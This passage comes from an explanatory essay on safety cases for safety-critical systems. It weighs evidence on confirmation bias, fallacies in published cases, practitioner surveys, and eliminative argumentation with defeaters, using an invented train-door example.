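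Ladkin has also seen assessors come under pressure to accept inadequate evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows a developer to reuse software that is "proven in use" if its record is adequately documented. Most people do not know what adequate documentation looks like and are indignant when they find out, so they press assessors to accept less. Ladkin would spell out the evidence required, which he thinks is necessary with or without safety cases. His example still gives Leveson some support, because it suggests that pressure has most effect where the requirements are loose, and safety-case regimes deliberately leave more for the developer to decide.

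### Challenge by a regulator

Peter Wilkinson wrote a longer reply to Leveson in 2011, a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and revised it in 2014, when he was an adviser to the US Chemical Safety Board. He had regulated North Sea oil platforms for ten years, helped develop the British safety-case regime, and was the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he has both first-hand knowledge of these regimes and a stake in their reputation.

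Wilkinson accepts that Leveson's points about confirmation bias are important. He replies that this bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator, which he thinks she discusses too little. He considers most of her recommendations sensible and already standard practice in both countries.

This answer depends on having good regulators. Leveson doubts that the United States could find regulators able to evaluate any argument a company might make, or that its government would pay for enough of them. Wilkinson himself observes that regulators in Britain and Australia seem to have been somewhat better than those in the US, with somewhat higher status and pay. The two disagree less than it appears, since both think a safety case is risky without a capable regulator.

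Even a capable regulator usually gets involved after the author has decided which evidence to gather. *Assurance 2.0* similarly describes outside reviewers as a good defence against confirmation bias, but notes that they typically take part only occasionally, and mostly near the end. A reviewer can see that a claim has weak support, but will find it much harder to notice that a relevant incident report is missing.

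Wilkinson and Leveson also disagree about accident rates. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that the published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the British figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety-case regime began, so they cannot show how accident rates changed when it was introduced. In 2014 Leveson called it "dicey at best" to tie countries' accident rates to their ways of regulating. This seems right, and it counts against her earlier claim.

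A 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the British safety-case regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, preparing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations in a structured way. The review dealt with perceived benefits, so much of this is probably opinion. Still, it suggests that the effect of writing a safety case depends on what the company would otherwise have done. For a company that had never looked for hazards systematically, even a somewhat biased search could be an improvement.

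### Hobbs's experiment on notation

None of this evidence comes from an experiment on safety cases, but Chris Hobbs, an engineer at BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for safety-critical products, ran one. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) examines whether the notation used to write a safety argument influences its structure. In his abstract, Hobbs presents the question as urgent because earlier researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

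Four years later, in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs summed up his result as "some evidence" that using GSN leads to confirmation bias. His reason, much the same as Haddon-Cave's, is that an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument for safety. GSN also had few ways to express doubt. An author could colour a claim yellow to show there was evidence against it, but the notation provided no way to work out how this affected the rest of the argument.

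Evidence described only as "some evidence" should carry modest weight. Hobbs's explanation also concerns the goal more than the boxes and arrows, since an author arguing in prose that "the system is safe" faces the same temptation. Hobbs's employer kept GSN and changed what it asked its engineers to look for. A notation could also change the structure of arguments without making them any less sound. Most importantly, an experiment on notation compares ways of writing a safety case, so it doesn't test Leveson's claim that engineers would do better with a different task altogether.

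### What psychologists have found

There is far more evidence from outside engineering. Greenwald and colleagues (1986) described confirmation bias as "a very general phenomenon", citing experiments in which people kept believing discredited hypotheses or selectively remembered information that fitted their opinions.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task that shows how the bias can affect testing. The experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether those obey it too. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up in twos" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times, and confidently announce that rule. The actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3, which should fail if the guess is right, would have exposed the mistake. The 600 attempts to open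 the train door on a dry track were a little like trying 8, 10, 12, which the participant already expected to pass.

People can learn to do better at this. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports that participants trained to approach the problem through opposites were significantly more successful at finding the rule. This is probably because opposites are easy to think of. Someone who has "even" in mind can quickly think of "odd" and try a test that might fail.

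People's goals can also limit the evidence they see. In the experiments in *Reducing the causal illusion*, participants judged how well a treatment healed patients. People in this position usually try to heal as many patients as possible, so they give the treatment very often and learn little about how many patients would have recovered without it. The more often participants gave the treatment, the stronger their illusion that it worked. Offering some participants money, either at the start or just before they gave their judgement, did not seem to reduce the illusion.

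These participants ended up with one-sided data by pursuing a reasonable goal, without having to misread or hide anything. This is quite close to what Leveson fears. It also suggests that rewarding engineers for getting the answer right may not help much if their work never produces unfavourable evidence, although laboratory payments are a poor guide to the effects of career incentives or delivery deadlines.

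*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the classic test of a remedy. It reports two experiments with 150 participants in total. One was about how people assess new evidence on a social issue. A supporter of the death penalty, for instance, may find flaws mainly in the studies that count against it. The other was about how people test their impression of someone's personality. The researchers got some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than being told to be fair did.

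The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises authors to argue without bias, which resembles the weaker instruction. It also suggests that they ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?", which is closer to the instruction that worked better.

A more recent controlled test found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a figure that could anchor their judgement. The table compares participants who saw a high figure with those who saw it and also had to consider the opposite. Each comparison involved roughly 135 people.

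| Measure | High figure only | High figure, and consider the opposite | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the supplier on cost | 6.21 | 5.75 | 0.33 |
| Rating of the supplier on service | 5.30 | 5.09 | No reliable difference |
| Likelihood of using the supplier again | 73.5% | 68.2% | 0.31 |

An effect size of 0.3 means the groups differed by about a third of the typical spread between individuals, which is usually considered small. The differences in cost and reuse are statistically significant only because the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction. Under the stricter two-sided test, both would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold, though the cost rating would miss it only narrowly. The study concerns anchoring rather than confirmation bias, but anchoring is still relevant to safety, since a good past record convinced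 people that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of the field, describes two possible reasons why considering the opposite works. People who think about an opposing possibility may simply settle on an answer between it and their original view, or they may feel less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would make an overconfident person's answer look less biased without that person having learnt anything.

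A uniform drop in confidence would be of little use for safety cases. An engineer who became 10 per cent less confident in every case would be no better at telling the sound one with the greased-rail tests from the unsound one with the dry-track tests. Thinking in opposites helped with Wason's task because participants could then try a new triple and learn from the answer. Participants who only give a rating cannot do this. If this is the important difference, asking engineers why the system might be unsafe will help mainly when they have the time and access to check.

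The doubts can come from someone other than the person who holds the belief. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares several remedies for people who still believe something after learning it was made up. One asks them to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, another gives them three such arguments to think about, and a third trains them to be aware of the bias. The researchers report success with the supplied arguments and the awareness training. This suggests that a reviewer who supplies specific objections to a safety case may help even an author who cannot think of any.

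### From the laboratory to engineering

Engineers are prone to confirmation bias. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* reports that software professionals tend to search only the familiar parts of archived documentation and overestimate how complete their searches are. Teams that compare alternative designs tend to ignore results that don't fit their preconceptions, and programmers sometimes misidentify the cause of a failure. The survey also links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished products. People who write safety cases do a lot of searching, comparing and testing, so it would be surprising if they avoided this bias.

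The effects may differ in size for safety engineers. A participant in a psychology experiment typically works alone, briefly, on a problem that has no consequences. A safety engineer may spend months on a case, with colleagues, standards and an assessor who will ask questions, all of which could reduce the bias. But the engineer may also have designed the system and may work for a company that needs to sell it, which could increase the bias. It is hard to guess which differences matter more, so a figure such as 0.3 from the supplier experiment should not be treated as a forecast for engineers.

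Asking people to show that a system is unsafe also has drawbacks that a short experiment will not reveal. They may be biased toward that conclusion and hold up a good system over remote or imaginary dangers. *Assurance 2.0* warns that excessive conservatism produces long cases padded with evidence "just in case" and can lead to the rejection of good systems. In the *NYTimes* exchange, Squair (2014) says he would trust safety cases more if they had to face "pitiless non-advocate reviews", and more still if their authors argued that the system was unsafe. He treats "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis, which people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it. On this view, failing to show that a system is unsafe is informative only if the attempt was serious.

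### Three claims of unequal strength

People who set out to show something tend to find support for it. This is well established for software professionals as well as for participants in psychology experiments. Neither Wilkinson nor White really disputes it, and Ladkin's doubts are mostly about assessors.

There is much less reason to believe that the safety-case format makes the bias worse. The direct evidence for this is Hobbs's finding about one notation, and the evidence against it is mostly the experience of people who work with safety cases and approve of them. In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign engineers to three groups and give each group the same system with known flaws. One group would write a safety case, another would follow a prescribed procedure, and the third would try to show that the system was unsafe. The researchers would then count the flaws each group found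 and the false alarms it raised. Until someone does this, Leveson's claim about the format is a plausible conjecture.

Asking people to consider the opposite conclusion reduces bias in the laboratory, and seems to work better than asking them to be fair. The benefit can be small, and none of these experiments measured whether engineers found more real faults in a real system. Since the instruction is easy to try, it seems worth adopting before anyone has tested this, as long as the engineers have time to investigate the doubts they raise.

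## Errors in published safety cases and surveys of practice

Laboratory experiments cannot show how often faulty reasoning gets into real safety cases. Finding out requires reading the cases, and companies keep most of them confidential. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues suspected from their earlier studies of accidents that safety arguments often contain fallacies, meaning patterns of reasoning in which the reasons given do not support the conclusion. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), they looked for public safety cases and found eight, from fields including air traffic management, railways and nuclear engineering. They picked three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow.

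Two of the three safety cases came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One was an argument for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically, so that the same airspace could hold more traffic. The other was a preliminary study for a safety case covering the airspace of all EUROCONTROL's member states. The third case was for a proposed radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Its claim was that the store would meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.

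Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then pooled their notes and agreed on which of the marked arguments were fallacious. For the EUROCONTROL cases they read only the main GSN diagrams.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
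| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the vertical separation case, 16 of the 29 fallacies were "using the wrong reasons", which means supporting a claim with irrelevant evidence. There were also four hasty generalisations, four uses of ambiguous or misleading language, three wrong conclusions, one irrelevant distraction and one omission of key evidence. The whole-airspace case had six faults of language, four distractions, two omissions and two fallacies of composition, in which an author assumes that a whole has some property because its parts do. Both faults in the waste case were omissions. For example, a panel of experts advised on which scenarios to analyse, but the case left out which suggestions the panel had rejected and why.

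One of the "wrong reasons" was in a part of the vertical separation case about training flight crews. The claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the training design was valid. Four statements supported it, but only one was about validity. The other three stated that various aspects of the training had been specified, which doesn't show that the design was valid, because a fully specified programme can still teach pilots the wrong things.

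The whole-airspace study contains an example of the fallacy of composition. It proposed two arguments, one that went through the geographic areas in turn and one about the rules for the whole airspace. Neither covered how the areas interact, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next area. Aircraft could be at risk at the boundaries even if every area followed its own rules. The invented train door, whose parts all worked as intended, had a similar problem.

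Neither example shows that anyone was in danger. The crews' training may have been excellent, and the controllers may have had good handover procedures that the diagrams left out. The prose that Greenwell and colleagues skipped might have supplied some of the missing support. They examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems. A fallacy weakens the support for a claim, which matters if an official relies on it, but the claim may still be true.

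### How far the two readers agreed

The two readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Part of the disagreement comes from how they counted. The vertical separation case used one faulty inference repeatedly, and reader A marked only the first few instances, while reader B marked them all. Counting that inference once does not improve the agreement, because the case then has 15 faults and the repeated inference is the only one that both readers found. Each reader also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

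The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both readers missed. In the whole-airspace case, reader A found ten faults, including four of the eight that reader B found. If A found about half of all the faults, there were about 20 in total, so both readers missed about six in just two pages of diagrams. This assumes that all the faults were equally easy to spot. If some were obvious, both readers would tend to find those, and the true total would be higher.

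A review by one person is therefore weak evidence that an argument has no faults, even if that person knows some logic. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reader A found more kinds of fallacies because that reader had more experience with logic and argumentation.

The readers could also have been biased, since they expected fallacies and looked for them. The waste case is some evidence against this, because they found almost nothing wrong with it and withdrew one of their three criticisms. Both also thought it the most compelling of the three cases. In this small sample, the most persuasive case also had the fewest known faults, although the same two people judged both qualities.

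These totals are not a reliable estimate of the error rate in safety cases generally, because they come from only three cases, which the researchers chose for being readable. Public cases may also contain more or fewer errors than confidential ones. A company may take more care over a case it expects outsiders to read, but the EUROCONTROL documents were preliminary and may have been rougher than a finished case.

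Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for safety engineers from their own findings and five existing lists. They left out fallacies of wilful deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain any. Haddon-Cave's findings about BAE Systems seem to cast doubt on that assumption. They also left out some faults in refuting objections, because refutations "seldom appear in safety cases". This remark gives some support to the charge that safety cases are one-sided, since authors who seldom refute objections probably don't raise many.

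### Doubts that logic alone would not reveal

An argument can also fail because its author did not know something about the system or its surroundings. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to include these failures in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments published together with defeaters, and added arguments their own team had written for small drones. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers labelled the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories. Most of the examples concern drones.

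| Category | Source of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Faulty reasoning | "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly" |
| Contextual | Faults, human error or conditions in use | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | Poor data, tests or measures | The tests that set the wind limit did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | Missing, wrong or outdated requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
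| Structural | Weaknesses in the design | A short circuit damages the only transmitter |
| Adversarial | Deliberate interference | Someone jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, or chance | Random turbulence defeats obstacle avoidance |

The fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues studied all fit in the first category. Someone trained only in logic could find the circular argument about the battery, but a reviewer has to know how engineers tested the drone to ask about turbulence. The sliding train would be a contextual defeater, which a driver would be more likely to think of than a logician.

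Gohar and colleagues do not report how many defeaters fell into each category, so their study cannot show which kinds are common. Their sample would also have been unsuitable for this, because they excluded papers that presented part of an assurance case but mentioned no defeaters, and they often came across such papers. The remaining authors had already thought about doubts, and may be unusual in that respect.

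A safety case can list defeaters, or doubts about its argument, that nobody has thought hard about. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields, to work out what engineers should record about each doubt. They found that several published defeaters were too vague to use and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author leaves out serious doubts, or includes mostly minor ones, to make a case look robust, so a list of doubts can also be a means of persuasion. They propose a form for recording who raised the doubt, what it affects, how serious it is and what risk remains after mitigation, but accept that people could still game it.

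### What practitioners report

People who write and assess safety cases see far more of them than outside researchers do. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) is based on interviews with nine of the 45 people invited. The nine had between 6 and 25 years of experience and included software developers, safety analysts, university researchers and two assessors from a US federal agency.

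Seven of the nine said that the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors to communicate. Three said that writing one made them think more rigorously. One analyst described documenting an argument, noticing an assumption in it and wondering whether any evidence supported it. This is more or less what Lord Cullen hoped safety cases would do for the people who write them. But one of the federal assessors described the exercise as presenting a design to a stranger and "trying to convince them that it's safe and effective", which suggests that at least some regulators also expect persuasion.

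The participants then rated the benefits and difficulties from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Communication and rigorous thinking each averaged 3.86. The averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven people answered. The highest-rated difficulty was navigating very large cases. The worry that manufacturers might overlook or omit safety problems, through confirmation bias or conflicts of interest, ranked sixth out of seven, though it still averaged more than 3. This may be less of a problem in practice than critics think, or it may have ranked low because engineers notice unwieldy diagrams every day and may never notice their own bias.

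Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to believe an assurance case. The practitioners relied mainly on review by other people, often with the help of defeaters, and tended to distrust numerical confidence scores. Compliance was one of their motives for writing assurance cases. If reviewers usually agree as little as Greenwell's two readers did, practitioners may trust review too much.

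These studies are good evidence of what the work is like and what gets in the way, but much weaker evidence of whether it makes systems safer. Cheng and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and software safety events, where they were unlikely to meet many people who had given up on safety cases. Someone who has written safety cases for fifteen years also has an interest in believing that they work. Even a disinterested engineer would have trouble judging, because serious accidents are rare and someone who writes a worthless case will usually never find out. The participants' complaints deserve more trust than their praise, since criticising the practice does nothing for their standing.

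### The missing evidence on effectiveness

NASA commissioned a broader review, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), which drew on published literature and interviews. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly considered assurance cases effective. The review also identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases. Some concern the quality of the work, such as that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organise information better. Others concern approval and liability, such as that they offer an efficient route to certification and a robust way to establish due diligence. Another is that assurance cases succeed "where suitable", which is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a failed case was used in an unsuitable setting. None of the seven is a direct claim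 that assurance cases reduce accidents.

Sujan and colleagues compared six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Experts in each industry quickly reviewed the literature in early 2011, two other experts checked each review, and the results were discussed at a workshop. They found that industries had adopted safety cases for their "face validity", without waiting for empirical evidence, because stating the reasoning about safety seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit.

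The accident records they discuss do not establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. The rate of significant train accidents in Britain kept falling after railway safety cases became compulsory in 1994, but it had been falling before, and the government was privatising the railways at the same time. A review of the rules for hazardous chemical sites found no direct evidence that they had reduced the risk of accidents. Civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate and does not require safety cases for aircraft certification, so an industry can be very safe without them, although aviation also has mature rules for a familiar kind of product.

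Infusion pumps in the United States, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients, might have provided better evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps between 2005 and 2009, and later asked manufacturers for assurance cases. When Sujan and colleagues wrote, the FDA had not published incident rates for the period after it made this request.

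*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a 2021 paper by Habli and colleagues, calls the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". The researchers work at York, where much of the method originated, so they have no obvious reason to understate its value. They note that the NASA review relied entirely on literature and on what interviewees said about their own work, and that the literature contained very little systematic empirical research. They consider success stories from big projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

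They do not conclude that safety cases fail, mainly because one would expect a lack of good studies whether or not safety cases work. Companies rarely share their data, studies are slow and expensive, and managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare two methods. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that serious accidents in these industries are too infrequent for meaningful statistics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of installation has one serious accident per hundred years of operation, and that requiring safety cases would halve this rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need nearly 5,000 years of operation in each group, or almost 50 years of data from a hundred installations with safety cases and a hundred without.

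The alternatives to safety cases also lack evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that people know little about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "work" would mean. A regulator that dropped safety cases for lack of evidence would probably have to replace them with something equally untested. This is a good reply to the claim that prescriptive rules are proven, but it is not evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues accept that the money spent on safety cases might do more good elsewhere.

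They propose that researchers first spell out how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then test each step. One of their examples compares a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log and the standard documents for certifying aircraft software. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well each helped engineers understand and control the ways software could contribute to hazards, and would then count software-related safety events over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for familiar braking software but reduce such events for a pilotless aircraft that taxis by itself. The surveys, interviews and observation seem more useful than the event count, because they do not require waiting for accidents. Their measures would need care, however, because engineers who have just written a persuasive case may overestimate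 how well they understand the system.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still cited the 2021 paper to show that empirical evidence was lacking. Newer methods have the same problem. Gohar and colleagues tried their defeater cards on a drone and on a molecular program for uses such as drug delivery, but left user studies to future work.

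## Eliminative argumentation: building confidence by removing doubts

Greenwell and colleagues noticed that people who write safety cases seldom refute objections. Eliminative argumentation consists mostly of refuting them. Writers list the reasons to doubt a claim and try to remove them one by one, becoming more confident in the claim only as they succeed. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out the principles in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) at the Software Engineering Institute, a US Department of Defense-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They developed the method further until 2015.

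The author states a claim and asks what would make it false. For each answer, the author looks for evidence that rules it out, then asks why that evidence might be wrong and when it would fail to support the claim even if it were right. Every answer is a new doubt that also needs evidence or argument. The author stops when no further doubt would be credible, or leaves a doubt in the case as residual, meaning that someone has assessed the risk and accepted it.

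### The three types of defeater

Philosophers use the word "defeater" in the study of defeasible reasoning, which is good enough to act on but which new information can overturn. John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* describes such reasons as creating a presumption in favour of a conclusion. Goodenough and colleagues take two types of defeater from Pollock and one from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. They illustrate all three with an example adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which someone argues that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

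| Type of defeater | What it attacks | Doubt about Harry |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced his British citizenship |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was actually born in London |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | Both of Harry's parents were foreigners in Bermuda when he was born |

If the rebutting defeater is true, Harry is not British. If either of the other two defeaters is true, he might still be British. If he was born in London, he may well be British, and if both his parents are American, he may have moved to Britain later and become a citizen. But in both cases, the claim that he was born in Bermuda is no longer a good reason to think he is British.

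Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because the evidence can be entirely accurate, as it was for the train door.

### Eliminative induction

In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces the idea behind the method to Francis Bacon. Bacon complained in 1620 that people who simply list positive instances draw conclusions from too few facts. He wanted someone investigating heat to collect instances of it, such as summer sunlight and lightning, then similar instances without heat, and then instances where the amount of heat varied. The investigator would reject any hypothesis that even one of these instances contradicted. Support for a hypothesis grew with the variety of circumstances in which it had held.

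The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this more precise in the 1970s and illustrated it with Karl von Frisch's research on bees. To find out whether bees can tell colours apart, von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether they came back to it. Bees that returned a thousand times might still be following a smell, and a thousand more returns with the same smell would not rule that out. Von Frisch therefore varied the odour, shape and other features of the food source.

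Cohen proposed that each field of research should list the variables most likely to falsify its hypotheses, starting with the likeliest. The first test varies the first variable, the next varies the first two, and so on. A hypothesis that passes every test up to test i of n has support i|n. Repeating a test may show that an earlier result was a mistake, but it cannot increase a hypothesis's level of support.

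Counting favourable instances still has some value. If the 600 attempts to open the train door were a random sample of button presses in service, they would justify 99 per cent confidence that the controller wrongly obeys fewer than about 8 presses in 1,000. Another 600 refusals would lower that limit to about 4 in 1,000. But the team made every attempt on a dry track, so even 60,000 refusals there would be no evidence of how the controller behaves on wet leaves.

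Goodenough and colleagues hold that if a claim requires 15,000 tests without a failure, another 15,000 add nothing, because the first 15,000 have already removed the doubt. This seems counterintuitive, since a longer run does support a lower failure rate. But on their account, an author who wants credit for the extra tests should claim the lower rate and address the doubts about it.

### What i|n measures

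Goodenough and colleagues borrow Cohen's notation, i|n, but use it more loosely. They read it as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. A score of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts yet, not that the claim is false. A score of n|n means that no identified doubt remains, but this still falls short of certainty.

They illustrate the difference from probability with a program that has four blocks of code. They consider only gross errors, which make a block fail every time it runs. Suppose each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error. Before testing, the probability that the program has none is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. One successful test that runs three of the blocks raises this to 0.999. In their notation, the same test raises confidence from 0|4 to 3|4.

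The probability hardly changes because it already includes what the engineers believe about code of this kind, whereas the score changes a lot because it measures how much of this particular program anyone has checked. Someone deciding whether to use the program needs to know the probability, if there is a good basis for the figure of one in a thousand, but for a new kind of system there often isn't. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting any required probability into the claim itself, such as "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then listing the doubts about that claim.

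i|n should also not be read as a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves only one. The score also depends on how the author divides up the problem. The same small program has two possible paths from start to finish, and the same test covers one of them, so an author who argues by paths gets 1|2 from evidence that gives 3|4 to an author who argues by blocks. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot be compared directly, and that readers should concentrate on the doubts that remain.

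*Eliminative Induction*, a later paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, counts only the doubts at the ends of the branches, because more specific doubts replace each general doubt above them. It examines the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. Six doubts count towards the score and the evidence removes four, which gives 4|6. The two remaining doubts are whether the people who tried the keypad were typical users and whether they used it in typical conditions. These doubts are much more useful to a reader than the score.

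### The train door, doubt by doubt

The claim is that the doors do not open while the train is moving in passenger service. The author of the door case asks how this could be false and writes down three rebutting defeaters. By convention these begin with "Unless":

- Unless the controller obeys the button while the speed sensor shows movement.
- Unless a fault in the controller starts the door motor.
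- Unless a latch gives way.

The score is 0|3. The author then cites the 600 refused attempts, the fault analysis and the load tests on twenty latches. Each seems to remove one doubt, and the score rises to 3|3, where the original safety case stopped.

Next the author finds an undermining defeater, which begins with "But", for each piece of evidence. These three replace the original doubts in the count, so the score drops back to 0|3. The author also finds four undercutting defeaters, one for each of the three inferences from the evidence and one for the final step from the three hazards to the top-level claim, which brings the score to 0|7.

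| Type | Doubt | The author's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | But the team tested an old version of the controller software | Build records show that it was the version going into service |
| Undermining | But the fault analysis used an out-of-date wiring diagram | An inspector checked the diagram against a finished train |
| Undermining | But the supplier hand-picked the twenty latches | The test team drew them at random from the production line |
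| Undercutting | Unless the controller obeys the button below 5 km/h, the slowest speed tested | None |
| Undercutting | Unless two faults together start the motor | A calculation puts this below the rate that the regulator tolerates |
| Undercutting | Unless latches weaken with use | Latches held the same load after 500,000 openings |
| Undercutting | Unless a door can open in some way that is not on the list | Two engineers compared the list with the one for the previous model |

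Answering the undermining defeaters brings the score to 3|7, and answering three of the undercutting defeaters brings it to 6|7. The author could also ask whether someone forged the build records, but decides this is not credible and stops.

One doubt remains, about a train that is barely moving. The company could run more tests, change the design, or narrow the claim to speeds above 5 km/h. Goodenough and colleagues similarly suggest telling users not to operate a system below freezing if it fails in the cold. The company's safety manager instead assesses the risk and accepts the doubt as residual, so the score stays at 6|7.

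Then the brake engineer reads the case and adds an eighth doubt, the rebutting defeater "unless the wheels lock and slide, so that the sensor reads zero on a moving train." The engineer also points out that comparing the hazard list with the previous model's did not reveal this hazard, so the comparison is a poor reason to think the list is complete. The author has to reopen the doubt about the list, and the score falls to 5|8.

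Nobody has run a new test or found a mistake in an old one, so the count of favourable instances is still 600 out of 600. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes the same two moves, adding a defeater and "uneliminating" an old one, as responses to evidence against a claim. The brake engineer's argument deserves the same response, even though it comes with no new evidence.

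Suppose the company copies its rival, adds a radar speed sensor and tests the doors on greased rails. This evidence raises the doubts that grease is less slippery than wet leaves and that snow might block the radar. These two replace the doubt about sliding wheels, making nine in all. If further tests remove both new doubts, and a review with drivers and ten years of incident reports settles the doubt about the list, the score is 8|9. Only the doubt about very low speeds remains, as at 6|7. The doors are now much safer, but a reader who looked only at the number of remaining doubts would see no change.

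### Doubts that nobody has listed

The most serious objection is that nobody can list a doubt they have not thought of. An eliminative argument has this form:

1. If the claim is false, at least one of the listed doubts is true.
2. None of the listed doubts is true.
3. Therefore the claim is true.

Almost all the evidence in the door case supports the second line. The first line, which says that the list is complete, rests on two engineers and an old document. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, finds the same weakness in science, where researchers such as Einstein reached theories by ruling out alternatives. He argues that no advocate of eliminative reasoning has properly justified the initial list of possibilities, although he thinks a broader kind of evidence could justify it.

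Supporters of the method largely concede the point. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) write that listing doubts only shifts the question to whether the author has identified them all. Goodenough and colleagues admit that most newcomers are disturbed that people can always raise more doubts. They reply that this is true of every safety case, and that their method makes it "more explicit and reviewable".

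This is better than putting "All credible hazards have been identified" in an oval at the side of a diagram, because the author has to state the doubt about completeness as an undercutting defeater and then answer it. Diemert and colleagues suggest arguing from the experience of the people who searched for hazards and the method they followed, and telling the people who rely on the case that some doubt remains. Another option is to have two people list doubts separately and use the overlap to estimate how many both missed, as with Greenwell's two readers.

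None of this would have led the author to think of the sliding train, because that required knowledge of brakes. The method makes the problem of unlisted doubts visible but does not solve it. A score of n|n may even make the problem worse if a busy official takes it to mean that there is nothing left to worry about.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept that negative arguments can help counter confirmation bias, but they prefer to build a positive argument and use defeaters to challenge it.

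### Grave and trivial doubts

Counting also treats all doubts as equally important. Graydon gives the example of a claim about software that rests on test results. One doubt is that the team tested the wrong version of the software. Another is that random errors in a computer's memory corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Both are possible, but only the first is a serious concern. An author who has removed just one of them scores 1|2, whichever one it is.

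Cohen had seen this problem. He noted that for hypotheses about birds' plumage, whether the birds are mating may matter more than the temperature. To avoid the problem, he put the tests in order and made each include the ones before it, so that a higher rank always meant more support for the same kind of hypothesis. He also refused to compare ranks across different kinds of hypothesis. Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordering and add scores together across a whole argument. Graydon therefore thinks they should stop calling the result a "Baconian probability", and points out that nobody has shown that doubts are similar enough in importance for the counts to be useful.

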